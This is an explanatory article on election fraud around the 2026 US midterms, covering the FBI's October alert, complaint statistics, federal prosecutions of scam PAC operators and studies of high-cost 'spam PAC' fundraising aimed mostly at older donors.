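# Fake PACs, campaign investment pools and phony voter registration sites before the 2026 midterms

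## The FBI alert of 15 October 2026 and the terms it uses

Election scams are frauds that use a political campaign as cover. The people behind them pose as candidates, political committees, merchants or election offices, and they are after money or personal data, not votes. In the United States a national campaign gives them plenty to imitate, because supporters receive a stream of genuine requests to donate, buy a cap or check their voter registration. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), alert number I-101526-3-PSA, came out on 15 October 2026. That was 19 days before the midterms, the elections halfway through a president's term in which voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The FBI (Federal Bureau of Investigation) described four schemes:

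- In a campaign investment pool, scammers promise supporters a guaranteed return on money put into a candidate's campaign, payable once the candidate has won, and urge them to bring in others.
- In a political action committee scheme, scammers claim to collect for a genuine political committee, have no connection with it, and keep the donations.
- In an online purchase scheme, scammers take orders for political merchandise and ship nothing.
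- In a voter registration scheme, scammers send a text message or email telling people that they are not registered to vote, with a link to a counterfeit state registration page.

Scammers use the counterfeit page to collect personally identifiable information (PII), such as a birth date, a driver's licence number or a Social Security number. A criminal who has enough of it can apply for credit in someone else's name. The FBI added that scammers may also use the data to target the same people with further frauds.

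### Committees, donations and the regulator

A political action committee (PAC) is an organisation that raises and spends money to influence elections. Companies, unions, trade associations and single-issue groups run them. An ordinary PAC may give money directly to candidates, but the law limits how much it may give and how much it may accept from each donor. A super PAC may accept contributions of any size but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A candidate's campaign raises money through a candidate committee, which the candidate controls.

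Federal committees of all these types register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that publishes their finances and enforces campaign finance law. A committee active only in state or local races normally registers with a state or local authority, so its absence from the FEC's website does not prove that it is fake.

In the alert, the FBI uses the term "a legitimate Political Action Committee" loosely to include a candidate's campaign committee, which campaign finance law treats separately. The difference matters to donors because money given to a super PAC that supports a candidate never reaches that candidate's campaign account, even when the super PAC is honest.

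A scam PAC is a real or pretended committee that solicits political donations by deception and keeps the money or spends it on more solicitation. The FBI's description of the scheme covers only impostors with no tie to the committee they name. But the FBI also warned in its tips that some scam PACs may appear in the FEC's register, which extends the warning to registered organisations that collect under their own names.

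In an ordinary online donation, a supporter might get a text message from a House candidate and tap a link to a donation page. For most federal campaigns, that page runs on one of two large platforms, ActBlue for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans. The supporter enters an amount, card details, a name and an address, and usually an employer and occupation, because committees must report these for donors who give more than $200 in total. The platform charges the card, deducts a processing fee and sends the rest to the committee's bank account. The committee's treasurer records the donation and includes it in the next report to the FEC, which publishes the report online.

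Most of what makes a donation a regulated contribution happens after the donor pays. Before then, the donor has seen only a message and a web page, which anyone can copy. The genuine form also asks for a lot of personal information, so a fake one that asks for the same information does not look odd.

### Merchandise that never ships

The online purchase scheme is the simplest of the four. A seller sets up a web shop or a social media advertisement offering hats, shirts, flags or yard signs with a candidate's name, face or slogan on them. The buyer pays, but nothing arrives. The FBI classed this as ordinary non-delivery fraud with an election theme. The method does not depend on politics, but a campaign creates demand with a deadline, since a yard sign is worth little after polling day, and provides designs that buyers already recognise. Buyers may also think of the payment as a donation,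 because purchases from a campaign's official store count as contributions to the campaign. Many traders with no link to a campaign sell political shirts and deliver them. A sale is this kind of fraud only if the seller takes payment without intending to send the goods. The buyer can lose more than the price, because the order form also collects a name, a home address and a card number.

### What changed since October 2024

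The FBI presented the alert as an update of its *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024). It published that alert on 29 October 2024, a week before the presidential election, so the 2026 version gave voters 12 more days of notice. Both describe the same four schemes in the same order, and much of the wording is unchanged or only tightened. The sentence about recruiting others into the investment pool is identical. The paragraph on political committees is shorter and adds the nickname "ScamPACs". The merchandise paragraph no longer includes the statement that the seller has no association with the campaign. The FBI also cut the useful remark that the recipient of a voter registration message may already be registered.

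The main addition to the 2024 text is a passage on artificial intelligence (AI), in which the FBI wrote that scammers use AI tools to imitate candidates, campaigns, government bodies and trusted contacts. The FBI also expanded its advice on checking a committee's finances and removed the mention of a telephone hotline for victims aged 60 or over.

The FBI opened its 2024 alert by warning "about scammers exploiting" the election, but in 2026 it wrote that scammers "could exploit" the midterms and that such schemes "have previously exploited state and local elections". The last phrase is nearly word for word from 2024, and the FBI did not name the elections either time. The 2026 title still uses the present tense ("Scammers Exploit"), as does the passage on AI, but the FBI gave no victims, losses, arrests or cases from the 2026 campaign. The alert is therefore reasonable evidence that the FBI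 knew these schemes from earlier elections and thought they might return, but it provides no evidence of whether anyone ran them in 2026, or how often.

Some press coverage dropped the "could". *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026), published a day later on the security news site Help Net Security, quotes the FBI's cautious opening sentence accurately. But its headline suggests that voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a particular person's speech, is already happening to candidates in this campaign, although the FBI had described no such incident.

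The alert was one of three that the FBI published on 15 October. In another, the FBI (2026) asked people to report threats against election workers, a group it defined to include volunteers, contractors and vendors. In the third, on federal election crimes, the FBI (2026) listed vote buying, voting twice and lying about the time or place of an election. It also listed several offences involving campaign money: contributions above the legal limit, contributions from foreign sources, donations made through straw donors (people who give someone else's money under their own names), and the use of campaign funds for personal or unauthorised purposes.

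That last offence resembles the scam PAC. If the manager of a registered committee spends donations on a holiday, the conduct could count as misuse of funds under the election crimes alert and as deception of donors under the fraud alert. Both alerts list the local FBI field office, but for online reports the election crimes alert gives the FBI's general tip form and the fraud alert gives the Internet Crime Complaint Center. A donor who suspects a committee but does not know what is wrong with it could sensibly use either, which is one reason to doubt that any single FBI database holds all such reports.

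### What the complaint figures can and cannot count

The Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, is the FBI office that collects reports of online crime from the public and publishes alerts such as this one. According to an IC3 brochure, its analysts look for patterns in complaints, group related ones and refer them to law enforcement agencies for possible investigation. If certain criteria are met, the office can also alert a bank quickly enough to freeze the money.

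The FBI's latest annual report on internet crime, the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), lists 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 and reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. IC3 received 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

IC3's data don't show how much people lose to election scams, because IC3 assigns each complaint to one of 26 crime types, none of which covers elections. Its three additional labels, for cryptocurrency, AI and crimes against children, don't identify election scams either. Complaints about the four schemes must therefore be spread across much larger categories. The table pairs each scheme with the types that seem closest under IC3's definitions. These pairings are inferences, and the figures cover all fraud of each type, political or not.

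| Scheme in the alert | Closest IC3 crime types | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign investment pool | Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion |
| Scam PAC | Charity | 662 | $7.9 million |
| | Other | 20,031 | $512 million |
| Merchandise that never ships | Non-payment/non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 million |
| Fake voter registration page | Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million |
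| | Identity theft | 31,675 | $186 million |

Some of the schemes fit IC3's categories poorly. IC3 defines charity fraud by reference to legitimate charities, and a PAC is not a charity. It defines phishing as using a deceptive message that seems to come from a company to make someone reveal data, log in to a fake site or send money, but the false registration page imitates a state government. "Government impersonation" sounds closer, but IC3 reserves it for attempts to collect or extort money. The merchandise scheme fits its category well, but the average reported loss there was about $8,900, so the losses of a few hundred people who each lost the price of a hat would be hard to notice in the total.

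A count of election scams would have to come from the complaints themselves. In *Consumer Protection*, testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, Bagdoyan (2026) explained that IC3's form has no preset field for marking a complaint as a scam. People describe what happened in their own words, and analysts assign the crime type afterwards. The FBI can produce special totals on request, and it estimated for the auditors that scams of all kinds accounted for 589,355 complaints and $10.55 billion in losses in 2023. In principle it could also search the narratives for candidates' names or the word "PAC". It does not appear to have published the result of any such search for the 2026 campaign, either in the alert or between polling day on 3 November and early December. The annual report cannot provide a count for that campaign because it covers 2025, a year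 with no federal general election.

The larger problem is that most victims never report to IC3. Bagdoyan cited a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. The polling company Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults in January and February 2026. According to *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026), an Associated Press report on the survey, 13% of those scammed in 2025 had told federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, and 55% had told a bank or other financial institution. Of those who did not report, 75% thought it would make no difference to getting their money back, and 58% were unsure where to go. For *Scams in the US are at a record high*, Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026) interviewed 58 people who had lost money to online scams, and they wrote that most victims stay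 silent because of embarrassment.

The people who do complain to IC3 also seem to have lost more than most victims. Gallup (2026) estimated from the same survey that 15 million adults fell victim to financial scams in 2025 and lost about $68 billion, with a median loss of $500. The average loss was roughly $4,500 per victim, compared with $20,699 per IC3 complaint. The two averages are not fully comparable, because businesses also file with IC3 and its complaints include crimes other than scams, but the gap is wide. Political donations are often small, and someone who has lost $25 to a fake campaign page has little reason to fill in a federal form.

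Many of these people will not know that they have anything to report. Someone who buys a campaign hat notices when it doesn't arrive, and an investor in a campaign pool expects a payout after the election. But a donor expects at most a receipt, which an impostor can send as easily as a real committee can. Someone who entered a Social Security number on a fake registration page may not find out until an unfamiliar debt appears months later, and may never connect the debt with a text message about voting.

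## How sham political action committees take donations

In most of the best-documented prosecutions, the defendants set up their own committees, dealt with the FEC in the committees' names and lied to donors about how they would use the money. The FBI, by contrast, described the scheme as the work of impostors.

An impostor lies about who is asking for the donation, while the operator of a registered scam PAC lies about where the money will go. If a donor who paid an impostor calls the real committee, they should learn that it has no record of the gift. But calling a registered scam PAC connects the donor to the people running the scam, who can truthfully confirm that the donation arrived.

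Harold Russell Taub, a former candidate for the House of Representatives, collected donations for Keeping America in Republican Control, which he presented as a legitimate political committee. According to the Justice Department, he was operating unregistered committees. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to breaking federal campaign finance law. A judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison and ordered him to repay $1,102,439.

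The court record probably overstates the share of registered committees among scam PACs. Someone who registers a committee gives the FEC a treasurer's name and an address, opens a bank account and files reports, all of which helps investigators. An impostor with a copied web page and an account abroad leaves them much less evidence. The prosecutions therefore show in detail how registered scam PACs work, but not whether registered committees or impostors take more money from donors.

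### From the borrowed name to the FEC report

Kyle Prall, a Texas entrepreneur, ran a fairly small scheme that shows most of the steps in how sham committees take donations. In 2015 and 2016, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to Prison for Fraudulent Scheme*, he created several political committees, among them Feel Bern, HC4President and Trump Victory. The names referred to the presidential candidates Bernie Sanders, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Using a candidate's name costs almost nothing, because the candidate's campaign has already paid to make it familiar.

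Prall then advertised online for donations, promising that the money would pay for voters' transport to the polls, train volunteers to make calls and knock on doors, and help people get identity documents. Prall also promised that some of it would go directly to one of the candidates. Such specific promises make an appeal more convincing, but they are also risky for the person making them because an investigator can later compare each one with the bank records.

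Other operators have solicited donations by telephone. Richard Zeitlin owned a telemarketing business that made calls for Robert Piaro's committees. The Daily Beast reported that prosecutors alleged in an indictment that Zeitlin often told employees to mislead donors by presenting the committees as charities or as organisations that provided services directly. This approach relies on donors' trust in charities and doesn't require a candidate.

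A registered sham committee can take payments more easily than an impostor can. It can open a bank account in its own name and accept cards and cheques much as an honest committee does, so the payments can look normal. An impostor has to direct the money into an account that the real committee does not control. The FBI asked victims to report how they had paid, but did not say in the alert which payment methods impostors prefer.

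Getting the money out of the committee takes more care. Prall raised $548,428 and moved $205,496 of it to himself through sham limited liability companies, a type of business one person can set up and own. He also used the committees' debit cards for trips to Belize and Miami Beach, nightclub bottle service and a pet-cleaning fee. Less than $5,100, under 1% of the total, went to political causes. Prall spent other funds to bring in more contributions. Such spending keeps a scheme going and resembles ordinary fundraising costs, which can also be high at committees that break no law.

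Some donors eventually complain, and a registered committee must also file reports with the FEC. Prosecutors alleged that Zeitlin, after receiving complaints, had some employees delete electronic messages about the scheme. Other operators have given the FEC false information, including Christopher Richardson, who reported $4.8 million from donors who did not exist. An impostor posing as a real committee has no reports to file, and complaints are likely to go to the real committee, whose staff may not know who took the money.

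### Liberty Action Group and Progressive Priorities

Matthew Tunstall, Robert Reyes and Kyle Davies worked on a larger scale and collected donations from supporters of both parties. They ran Liberty Action Group PAC and Progressive Priorities PAC from 2016 until at least April 2017, five months after the presidential election. One claimed to support the Republican nominee and the other the Democratic nominee. The men solicited the money through robocalls and through radio, television and internet advertisements.

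Running a committee for each side shows how little the scheme depended on political conviction. An operator who targets only one side misses half the potential donors and may have to start again if that side's candidate drops out. With two committees, the same people could use the same suppliers and methods for both audiences, changing little except the name and message.

When Reyes pleaded guilty in 2022, he admitted that the committees had raised about $3.5 million and that he had received about $714,000 of it, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Pleads Guilty to $3.5 Million Scam-PAC Fraud*. The committees gave about $19 to legitimate political causes, or roughly half a cent for every $1,000 donated. The rest went to the men or paid for more fraudulent appeals.

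A year later, the Justice Department's *Three Individuals Sentenced for Soliciting Millions of Dollars in Contributions* put the total at approximately $4 million. Both figures cover the 2016 election cycle and the months after it, and the department did not explain the increase. The lower figure is what a defendant admitted, so prosecutors may have counted more money by the time of sentencing. The $19 appears only with the lower figure, but another half a million dollars in receipts would hardly change the proportion.

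Tunstall and Reyes took part of the money through a supplier. They told it to withdraw about $353,000 more from the two committees than it had earned and to pay the excess to shell companies (companies with no real business) that the two men controlled. If a supplier had done $10,000 of work, for example, it would withdraw $15,000 and send the extra $5,000 to a shell company. Anyone reading the committee's public accounts might see only a $15,000 payment to a firm that did provide services, which makes this method harder to spot than Prall's debit card spending.

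Reyes admitted that after the 2016 cycle he operated two more fraudulent PACs, Support American Leaders and Campaign to Support the President, and received about $95,000 from them. He agreed to forfeit $809,920.40, roughly his income from all four committees.

Tunstall and Reyes pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering. Tunstall received ten years in prison and Reyes received seven. Davies, who pleaded guilty only to conspiracy, received five years of probation.

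### The allegations against Jason Pallante

Prosecutors have accused Jason Pallante of Orlando, Florida, of both running his own committee and impersonating candidates. A grand jury indicted him on 10 December 2024, and the FBI arrested him the next day. He has not been convicted, and the Justice Department does not appear to have announced a plea, verdict or dismissal in the two years since, so what follows is the prosecution's account.

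Pallante operated America Great PAC, purportedly a super PAC. The Justice Department's *Florida Resident Indicted for Political Fundraising Fraud* says he created dozens of websites during the 2023–24 presidential primaries that purportedly supported particular candidates. He allegedly designed them to look like the candidates' own sites, with photographs of the candidate, the campaign's font and text in the first person, as if by the candidate. Graham's *Florida Man dupes unwitting Republican political donors out of $496K* lists six Republicans whom the sites purportedly supported: Nikki Haley, Donald Trump, Ron DeSantis, Vivek Ramaswamy, Mike Pence and Tim Scott.

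All the donations made through the sites allegedly went to America Great PAC, and none of the money supported the candidates the sites advertised. Prosecutors say Pallante spent some of the contributions on keeping the scheme running and took about $496,000 for himself, roughly $162,000 in 2023 and $334,000 in 2024.

A super PAC can lawfully praise a candidate and raise money to help that candidate without permission, so a website that supports Haley is not evidence of fraud merely because her campaign did not build it. The case depends on whether Pallante meant donors to think they were paying the campaign, and on what he did with the money. The Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Man Charged with Political Fundraising Fraud Using a Scam PAC* also reports prosecutors' allegation that Pallante accepted cheques made out to candidates or their campaigns, and that the money went to his committee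 without the donors' knowledge. A cheque made out to a candidate is a clear record of whom the donor meant to pay, which an online donation form does not provide.

The FEC had dealt with Pallante and America Great PAC before the websites appeared. In March 2022, according to the FEC's *ADR 1062*, the commissioners voted 6–0 to approve a settlement with the committee and with Pallante as its treasurer, in a case from the 2020 election cycle. The settlement included a $9,325 penalty and attendance at an FEC seminar. It is not evidence that anyone defrauded donors in 2020. A donor who looked the committee up would have found a real organisation with several years of history.

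### How much a name can do

Prosecutors can show that donors gave money after seeing a borrowed name or copied design. They do not have to show how many people would have given without it, and the cases above include no estimate of that number.

The nearest experiment concerns the names of PACs. *Don't Trust The Name On The PAC* (Techdirt, 2026), by the legal scholars Brian Sheppard and Andrew Moshirnia, studies what they call tactical naming, the choice of a name meant to manipulate how voters see a law or a committee. In one example from the 2026 primaries, two PACs called Real Change and Lead Left attacked Democratic candidates with advertisements that seemed to come from the left. People who signed up for Real Change's emails received confirmations routed through the web domain of Cavalry LLC, a Republican communications firm.

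Sheppard and Moshirnia recruited more than 650 people through Prolific, an online service that finds participants for academic studies. The sample was balanced by gender and varied in age, but was somewhat better educated than the US population. Participants assessed four proposed laws, then assessed them again after learning that a PAC sponsored each one. Comparing the two assessments shows how much information about the sponsor changed participants' views. The researchers varied whether the PAC's name matched the law's political direction. They concluded that deceptive naming works, even on politically savvy people who pay attention to such names.

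The finding makes it more plausible that names like Progressive Priorities help a scammer, since people seem to infer an organisation's politics from its name alone. But the participants were judging laws, not deciding whether to hand over money and usually a card number. The experiment also tested political labels, not a candidate's photograph and typeface, which could well be more persuasive. And the committees that Sheppard and Moshirnia describe wanted to influence elections, whereas a scam PAC doesn't need votes as long as its name keeps donors from asking questions before they pay.

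### Jack Daly's conviction and return to fundraising

In 2017 Jack Daly and a fellow lawyer, Nathanael Pendley, founded Draft PAC to persuade David Clarke, then sheriff of Milwaukee County, to run for the Senate in Wisconsin. Draft committees can be genuine, but Clarke had said publicly that he would not run and had called this one a scam. According to Roll Call's *Guilty pleas in 'scam PAC' case tied to 2017 Wisconsin Senate race*, the two men carried on anyway and gave the FEC misleading information about the group's treasurer. They raised $1.6 million, most of which, prosecutors said, paid for further fundraising that benefited them personally.

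Daly pleaded guilty in June 2023. That December a judge sentenced him to four months in prison, fined him $20,000 and ordered him to repay nearly $70,000, about 4% of what the committee had raised. Prosecutors had said that Daly targeted vulnerable people, including elderly veterans and a woman with Alzheimer's disease. The judge was not persuaded that the defendants had put donors at risk, saying, "It's the donor that put themselves at risk". A victim's carelessness is generally no defence to fraud, but a judge who blames the donors is less likely to impose a long sentence.

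By then Daly already had a new consulting firm, Better Mousetrap Digital, founded in September 2023. NOTUS's *A Fundraiser Convicted of Defrauding 'Vulnerable' Victims Is Back*, an investigation from autumn 2025, traced nearly $18 million in payments to the firm from dozens of federal Republican committees for digital fundraising, donor lists and other services. The committee that works to elect Republican senators spent more than $5.2 million with the firm, and the Republican National Committee spent more than $1 million.

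NOTUS did not accuse the new firm of defrauding anyone, and the $18 million is what clients paid, not Daly's personal income. Daly had admitted guilt in his plea agreement, but through his lawyer he disputed the scope of that plea. He was also asking a court to overturn his conviction, arguing that earlier lawyers had advised him badly.

Daly continued to get campaign work after the conviction, partly because campaigns often do not know who is working for them. Senator Markwayne Mullin's campaign told NOTUS that it had been unaware of Daly's history and would stop using the firm. The 1776 Project PAC, which had paid the firm about $151,000, described Daly as the vendor of a vendor. Campaigns also pay to rent lists of names, and Mullin's joint fundraising committee spent $4,969 on list rental in one transaction. A list of people who have already given to political causes is therefore worth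 money, and a scam PAC that builds one may be able to sell it after the donations are gone.

### The charges prosecutors use

Prosecutors in these cases mostly use general fraud laws that apply equally to fake charities and worthless investments. None of the cases involves a special federal offence of running a scam PAC.

Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money through false statements or promises that uses electronic communications such as a phone call, a broadcast or a website. Mail fraud is the same kind of scheme carried out through the post or a delivery company. Each carries up to 20 years in prison per count. Kelley Rogers, a political consultant who founded several scam PACs, pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Fraudulent Scheme to Solicit Millions of Dollars*. Prall admitted one count of mail fraud. Pallante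 faces three counts of mail fraud and four of wire fraud.

For either charge, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to deceive. Spending 90% of donations on more fundraising is not enough by itself, because an honest committee that is incompetent or has high fundraising costs might do the same. Promising to drive voters to the polls with no plan to do so, or asking for money to recruit a candidate who has publicly refused to run, is much stronger evidence of intent.

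A false statement to the FEC deceives the government rather than the donor. It gives prosecutors a second charge to bring against the operators of registered committees, who must either disclose where the money went or lie about it. Tunstall, Reyes and Davies each admitted conspiring both to commit wire fraud and to cause false statements to the FEC. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and prosecutors can charge it alone. Daly was convicted of a single count of conspiracy, as the transcript of his *Sentencing Hearing* (2023) shows. Money laundering is moving the proceeds of a crime in a way that hides their origin, for instance through shell companies.

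The amount raised is a poor guide to the punishment. Bishop (2025), in *PAC Treasurer Avoids Prison For $26.4M Fundraising Fraud*, reported that a Manhattan judge gave a former treasurer of several PACs 30 months of home detention. Those committees had raised almost 50 times as much as Prall's, mostly in small donations for veterans and other causes, yet Prall went to prison for 36 months. Judges also consider each person's role, cooperation with investigators and personal circumstances. Going by these cases, a scammer could expect anything from probation to ten years.

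### The delay between offence and sentence

The prosecutions came long after the campaigns in which donors lost their money. The table measures each delay from the scheme's last known period, so people who gave earlier waited longer than the table shows.

| Defendant | When the scheme ran | Sentence | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Prall | 2015–2016 | 36 months in prison, 2019 | 3 years |
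| Matthew Tunstall | 2016 to at least April 2017 | 10 years in prison, 2023 | 6 years |
| Robert Reyes | 2016 to at least April 2017 | 7 years in prison, 2023 | 6 years |
| Kyle Davies | 2016 to at least April 2017 | 5 years of probation, 2023 | 6 years |
| Jack Daly | From 2017 | 4 months in prison, December 2023 | 6 years |
| Jason Pallante | 2023–2024 (alleged) | None announced | Not applicable |

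Three more federal elections took place between the 2016 campaign and Tunstall's sentencing, and Reyes ran two more committees during that time. If future cases move at the same pace, someone who ran a scam PAC in autumn 2026 would be sentenced between 2029 and 2032. That estimate is based on only five defendants in three cases, and it leaves out anyone investigators didn't catch.

Weak evidence does not explain all of the delay. Roll Call's analyst thought the case against Daly could not have been very hard to build, since Clarke had publicly denounced the committee while it was still raising money. Prosecutors can move faster, and they indicted Pallante in the same year as some of the alleged payments. Even then, the indictment came five weeks after the 2024 general election and months after the primaries the websites had exploited. Prosecutions may deter the next operator and recover some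 money, but they have rarely come in time to protect donors during the campaign.

### The Justice Department's action of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, three weeks after the midterms, the Justice Department (2026) announced what it called its largest-ever crackdown on scammers. Since an executive order of 6 March, prosecutors had acted in more than 400 cases against more than 800 defendants. The total includes new charges, extraditions, guilty verdicts and sentences, so many of the frauds must have begun well before 2026.

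Election schemes were not prominent in the announcement. IVN's *DOJ Announces Largest Fraud Crackdown in US History* (2026) listed no political fundraising among the kinds of fraud that federal authorities highlighted, which were cryptocurrency and other online investment scams, impersonation of officials, sexual extortion for money, fake sweepstakes and inheritances, timeshare scams, and thefts of military pay. Two cases described in Markovic's *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (2026) also had nothing to do with the election. In one, Georgia prisoners allegedly used smuggled phones to demand fines for missed jury duty. In the other, a broker in Mexico sold the contact details of elderly Americans to dozens of scammers.

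The highlights cover only a handful of more than 400 cases, so the rest could include a scam PAC. But an election case would have been topical that month, and the absence of one from the highlights suggests that prosecutors had no major one ready to announce. That absence is much weaker evidence about what scammers did during the campaign, because three weeks after polling day is very early for charges compared with the earlier cases.

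## Registered committees that spend most donations on fundraising

In its October alert, the FBI told donors that high fundraising, consulting, compliance or administrative costs may indicate a scam PAC. The committees run by Kyle Prall and by Matthew Tunstall and his partners spent almost nothing on politics, so truthful accounts would have exposed them. But many committees that no prosecutor has charged also spend most of their donations on fundraising, and some have collected far more money than the convicted operators did.

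Costs can be high for ordinary reasons. A new committee has no list of supporters and must pay to find its first donors. Li (2021), in *Lemons in the Political Marketplace*, a preliminary study of alleged scam PACs, noted that treasurers often defend heavy fundraising costs as groundwork for a young organisation. Li also found no clear distinction between the observable conduct of scam PACs and that of legitimate ones. Compliance costs burden small committees most because accounting fees do not fall in proportion to donations.

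Some committees argue that their fundraising appeals are themselves political work. When the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, questioned the costs of a committee called BAMPAC, the committee's representative, Williams, admitted that most of the money raised went back into direct mail. But he argued that the letters also updated donors on current issues and polled their opinions. Spending donations this way isn't a crime, though donors may consider it a poor use of their money.

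### What turns waste into fraud

Wasting donations becomes fraud when someone obtains the money by telling a material lie with intent to deceive. A lie is material if it could affect a donor's decision to give.

Suppose two committees each raise $1 million and spend $900,000 of it on more fundraising. One asks supporters to "help us fight back" and doesn't say how it will use the money. The other promises that 80 cents of every dollar will pay for rides to the polls, although its manager never plans to provide any. Their accounts could look identical, but only the second committee's manager has committed fraud.

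A committee called Conservative Strikeforce claimed to have contributed $15,000 to a candidate's campaign but never did, according to court filings reproduced in *Political Parasites* (2023), a report by the office of Katie Porter, then a Democratic congresswoman from California.

Mass fundraising messages are usually vaguer. No court is likely to treat an exaggeration like "All hope is lost" as a statement of fact. But a "400% match" means that somebody will add $4 to every $1 donated. If nobody has agreed to do so, the statement is false, and its only purpose is to make people give. An invented match therefore looks closer to fraud than high fundraising costs do, even at a committee that spends its money well. None of the prosecutions described earlier was based on an invented match. Porter's office suggested that some members of Congress may resist a crackdown on scam PACs because it could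 apply to the fake triple matches in their own campaigns' appeals.

The same office applied the scam label broadly, including to the Lincoln Project, which raised $87 million to oppose Donald Trump's re-election in 2020. The group paid at least $27 million to a firm belonging to one of its founders, and another $13.3 million to a second contractor that also paid at least one founder. These payments warrant scrutiny, but the totals alone do not show that anyone lied to donors. A payment to a contractor can include the price of advertising that the contractor buys, and the Lincoln Project did run advertisements against Trump, as its donors expected.

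### The 2025 Mothership analysis

*The Mothership Vortex*, by the political scientist Adam Bonica (2025), traced the finances of a group of Democratic-aligned committees linked to the firm Mothership Strategies. Former staff of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party body that helps elect House Democrats, founded the firm in 2014. It specialises in high-volume, emotionally charged emails and text messages.

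Using FEC filings, Bonica found that the committees had raised about $678 million from individuals since 2018. They paid $159 million of it to Mothership and $22.5 million to a company that delivers text messages. At most $11 million, or 1.6% of the total, reached candidates, campaigns or national party committees. Bonica calls this percentage the "fundraising efficiency rate".

That rate is a poor measure of waste, because committees can legitimately spend money on things other than donations to candidates. An honest super PAC, which is barred from giving to candidates, would score close to zero. The calculation also leaves out the $19 million that the same committees reported paying for canvassing. In a follow-up post, *The Mothership Vortex: A Quick Update* (2025), Bonica accepted that some of the other spending could be legitimate and wrote that a very generous reading might raise the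 rate to between 10% and 20%.

Mothership called the analysis "completely inaccurate" in a statement quoted in *Those Constant Texts Asking You to Donate to Democrats Are Scams* (Lehmann, 2025). The firm said that it had raised over $400 million for dozens of campaigns and committees, and that it had passed most of the money it received on to its clients' other suppliers, such as advertising companies. If so, Mothership kept much less than the totals suggest, but the committees may still have spent that money on fundraising, because the advertisements could have been appeals for money. Bonica wrote that, as far as he could tell, none of this was illegal, which the word "scams" in Lehmann's headline obscures.

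### The August 2026 study of spam PACs

Bonica's larger study, published in August 2026, covers 145 Democratic-aligned committees that he calls spam PACs. He uses the term for registered committees that raise small donations through mass messaging and spend a disproportionate share of the money on fundraising. The term does not imply a crime.

Bonica started with more than 300 million donations that the FEC recorded from 2017 to 2025. Committees don't have to name donors who give $200 or less, but ActBlue reports every donation it passes on, so even $10 gifts made through it are traceable. He then matched donors to a commercial national voter file to estimate their ages. Most matches used both a name and a street address, and he gave less weight to the uncertain ones.

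To decide which committees were spam PACs, he looked at four features:

- reliance on firms that specialise in high-volume digital fundraising
- a concentration of donors aged 65 or over
- dependence on a core of people who give extremely often
- fundraising costs that are high in relation to donations from individuals

He checked the results using a collection of the committees' texts and emails and a statistical technique for finding patterns across many variables. He excluded candidates and party committees from the label and analysed them separately.

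The 145 committees had raised $1.4 billion since 2017. Almost half came from roughly 138,000 people, less than 1% of all Democratic donors, who had each given to spam PACs at least 100 times. Their average age was 75. They gave an average of about $5,000 each over nine years, but some gave far more. One 85-year-old retiree in Ohio made over 7,800 donations totalling more than $648,000 to Democratic causes of all kinds, including spam PACs.

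Bonica used donors' age and very frequent giving to identify the committees, so it is no surprise that their donors were old and gave often. The study is therefore weak evidence that mass messaging in general attracts older donors, but much better evidence of how much money is involved and how few people provide it, since those figures come from the donation records. Bonica also found that 70% to 85% of the displays of the largest spam PACs' fundraising advertisements on Meta's platforms went to users aged 65 or over, who make up 14% of its adult users in the United States.

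A donor's age and how often they give do not show that they were deceived. Donation records can't distinguish a retired person who knowingly gives $10 every day from a donor who has lost track of what they have given or has dementia.

The study also shows that high fundraising costs are weak evidence about any single committee. Bonica estimated that fundraising took 8 cents of each Democratic campaign dollar in 2008 and more than 50 cents by 2024. Jordan Wood's Senate campaign in Maine raised nearly $4 million and paid more than $2 million to one fundraising and consulting firm. If more than half counts as "high", the FBI's warning sign now applies to much ordinary Democratic fundraising.

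### Replies from the committees and firms

The objections were more about donors' ages than about money. Lawyers for Mothership argued that older Americans are more engaged in politics and better able to afford donations, so a fundraiser would attract them without targeting them. They also called Bonica's age estimates unreliable, citing an earlier study he wrote with Jacob Grumbach that put the median age of people who donated to candidates in 2020 at 59. But that study used the same matching method, and its figure suggests that spam PAC donors are unusually old even for political donors.

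Lawyers for the DCCC and its Senate counterpart, the DSCC, wrote that the committees do not target the elderly and have neither the technology nor the data to do so. Bonica replied that he had described who responds to the messages and had not claimed that anyone aimed them by age. The donation records support that description but not his statement a year earlier, in *Spam PACs Raise Money by Deceiving Seniors* (Bonica, 2025), that "the targeting is deliberate".

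End Citizens United, a committee that Mothership's founders helped set up in 2015, paid the firm about $20 million up to 2023. The committee confirmed that Mothership had helped launch it and had run its digital fundraising, but said the firm had not had a say in its decisions since 2016 or worked for it in more than three years.

Bonica published the study in his own newsletter after two publications had dropped it. According to *With Fear and Favor* (Bonica, 2026), the opinion section of *The New York Times* invited him to write the article and set a publication date of 17 February. After the *Times* asked the subjects for comment, lawyers for the two party committees sent a letter demanding that it not publish. The *Times* eventually dropped the article, telling Bonica that projects often go unpublished and that it does not withhold vetted work because outsiders disagree with it. Lehmann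 (2026), in *Democrats Really, Really, Really Don't Want People Investigating Their Scammy Fundraising*, reported two further explanations from the *Times*: the piece was "too investigative" for the opinion section, and nobody had fully fact-checked it. Bonica disputes the second and says he has the correspondence to disprove it.

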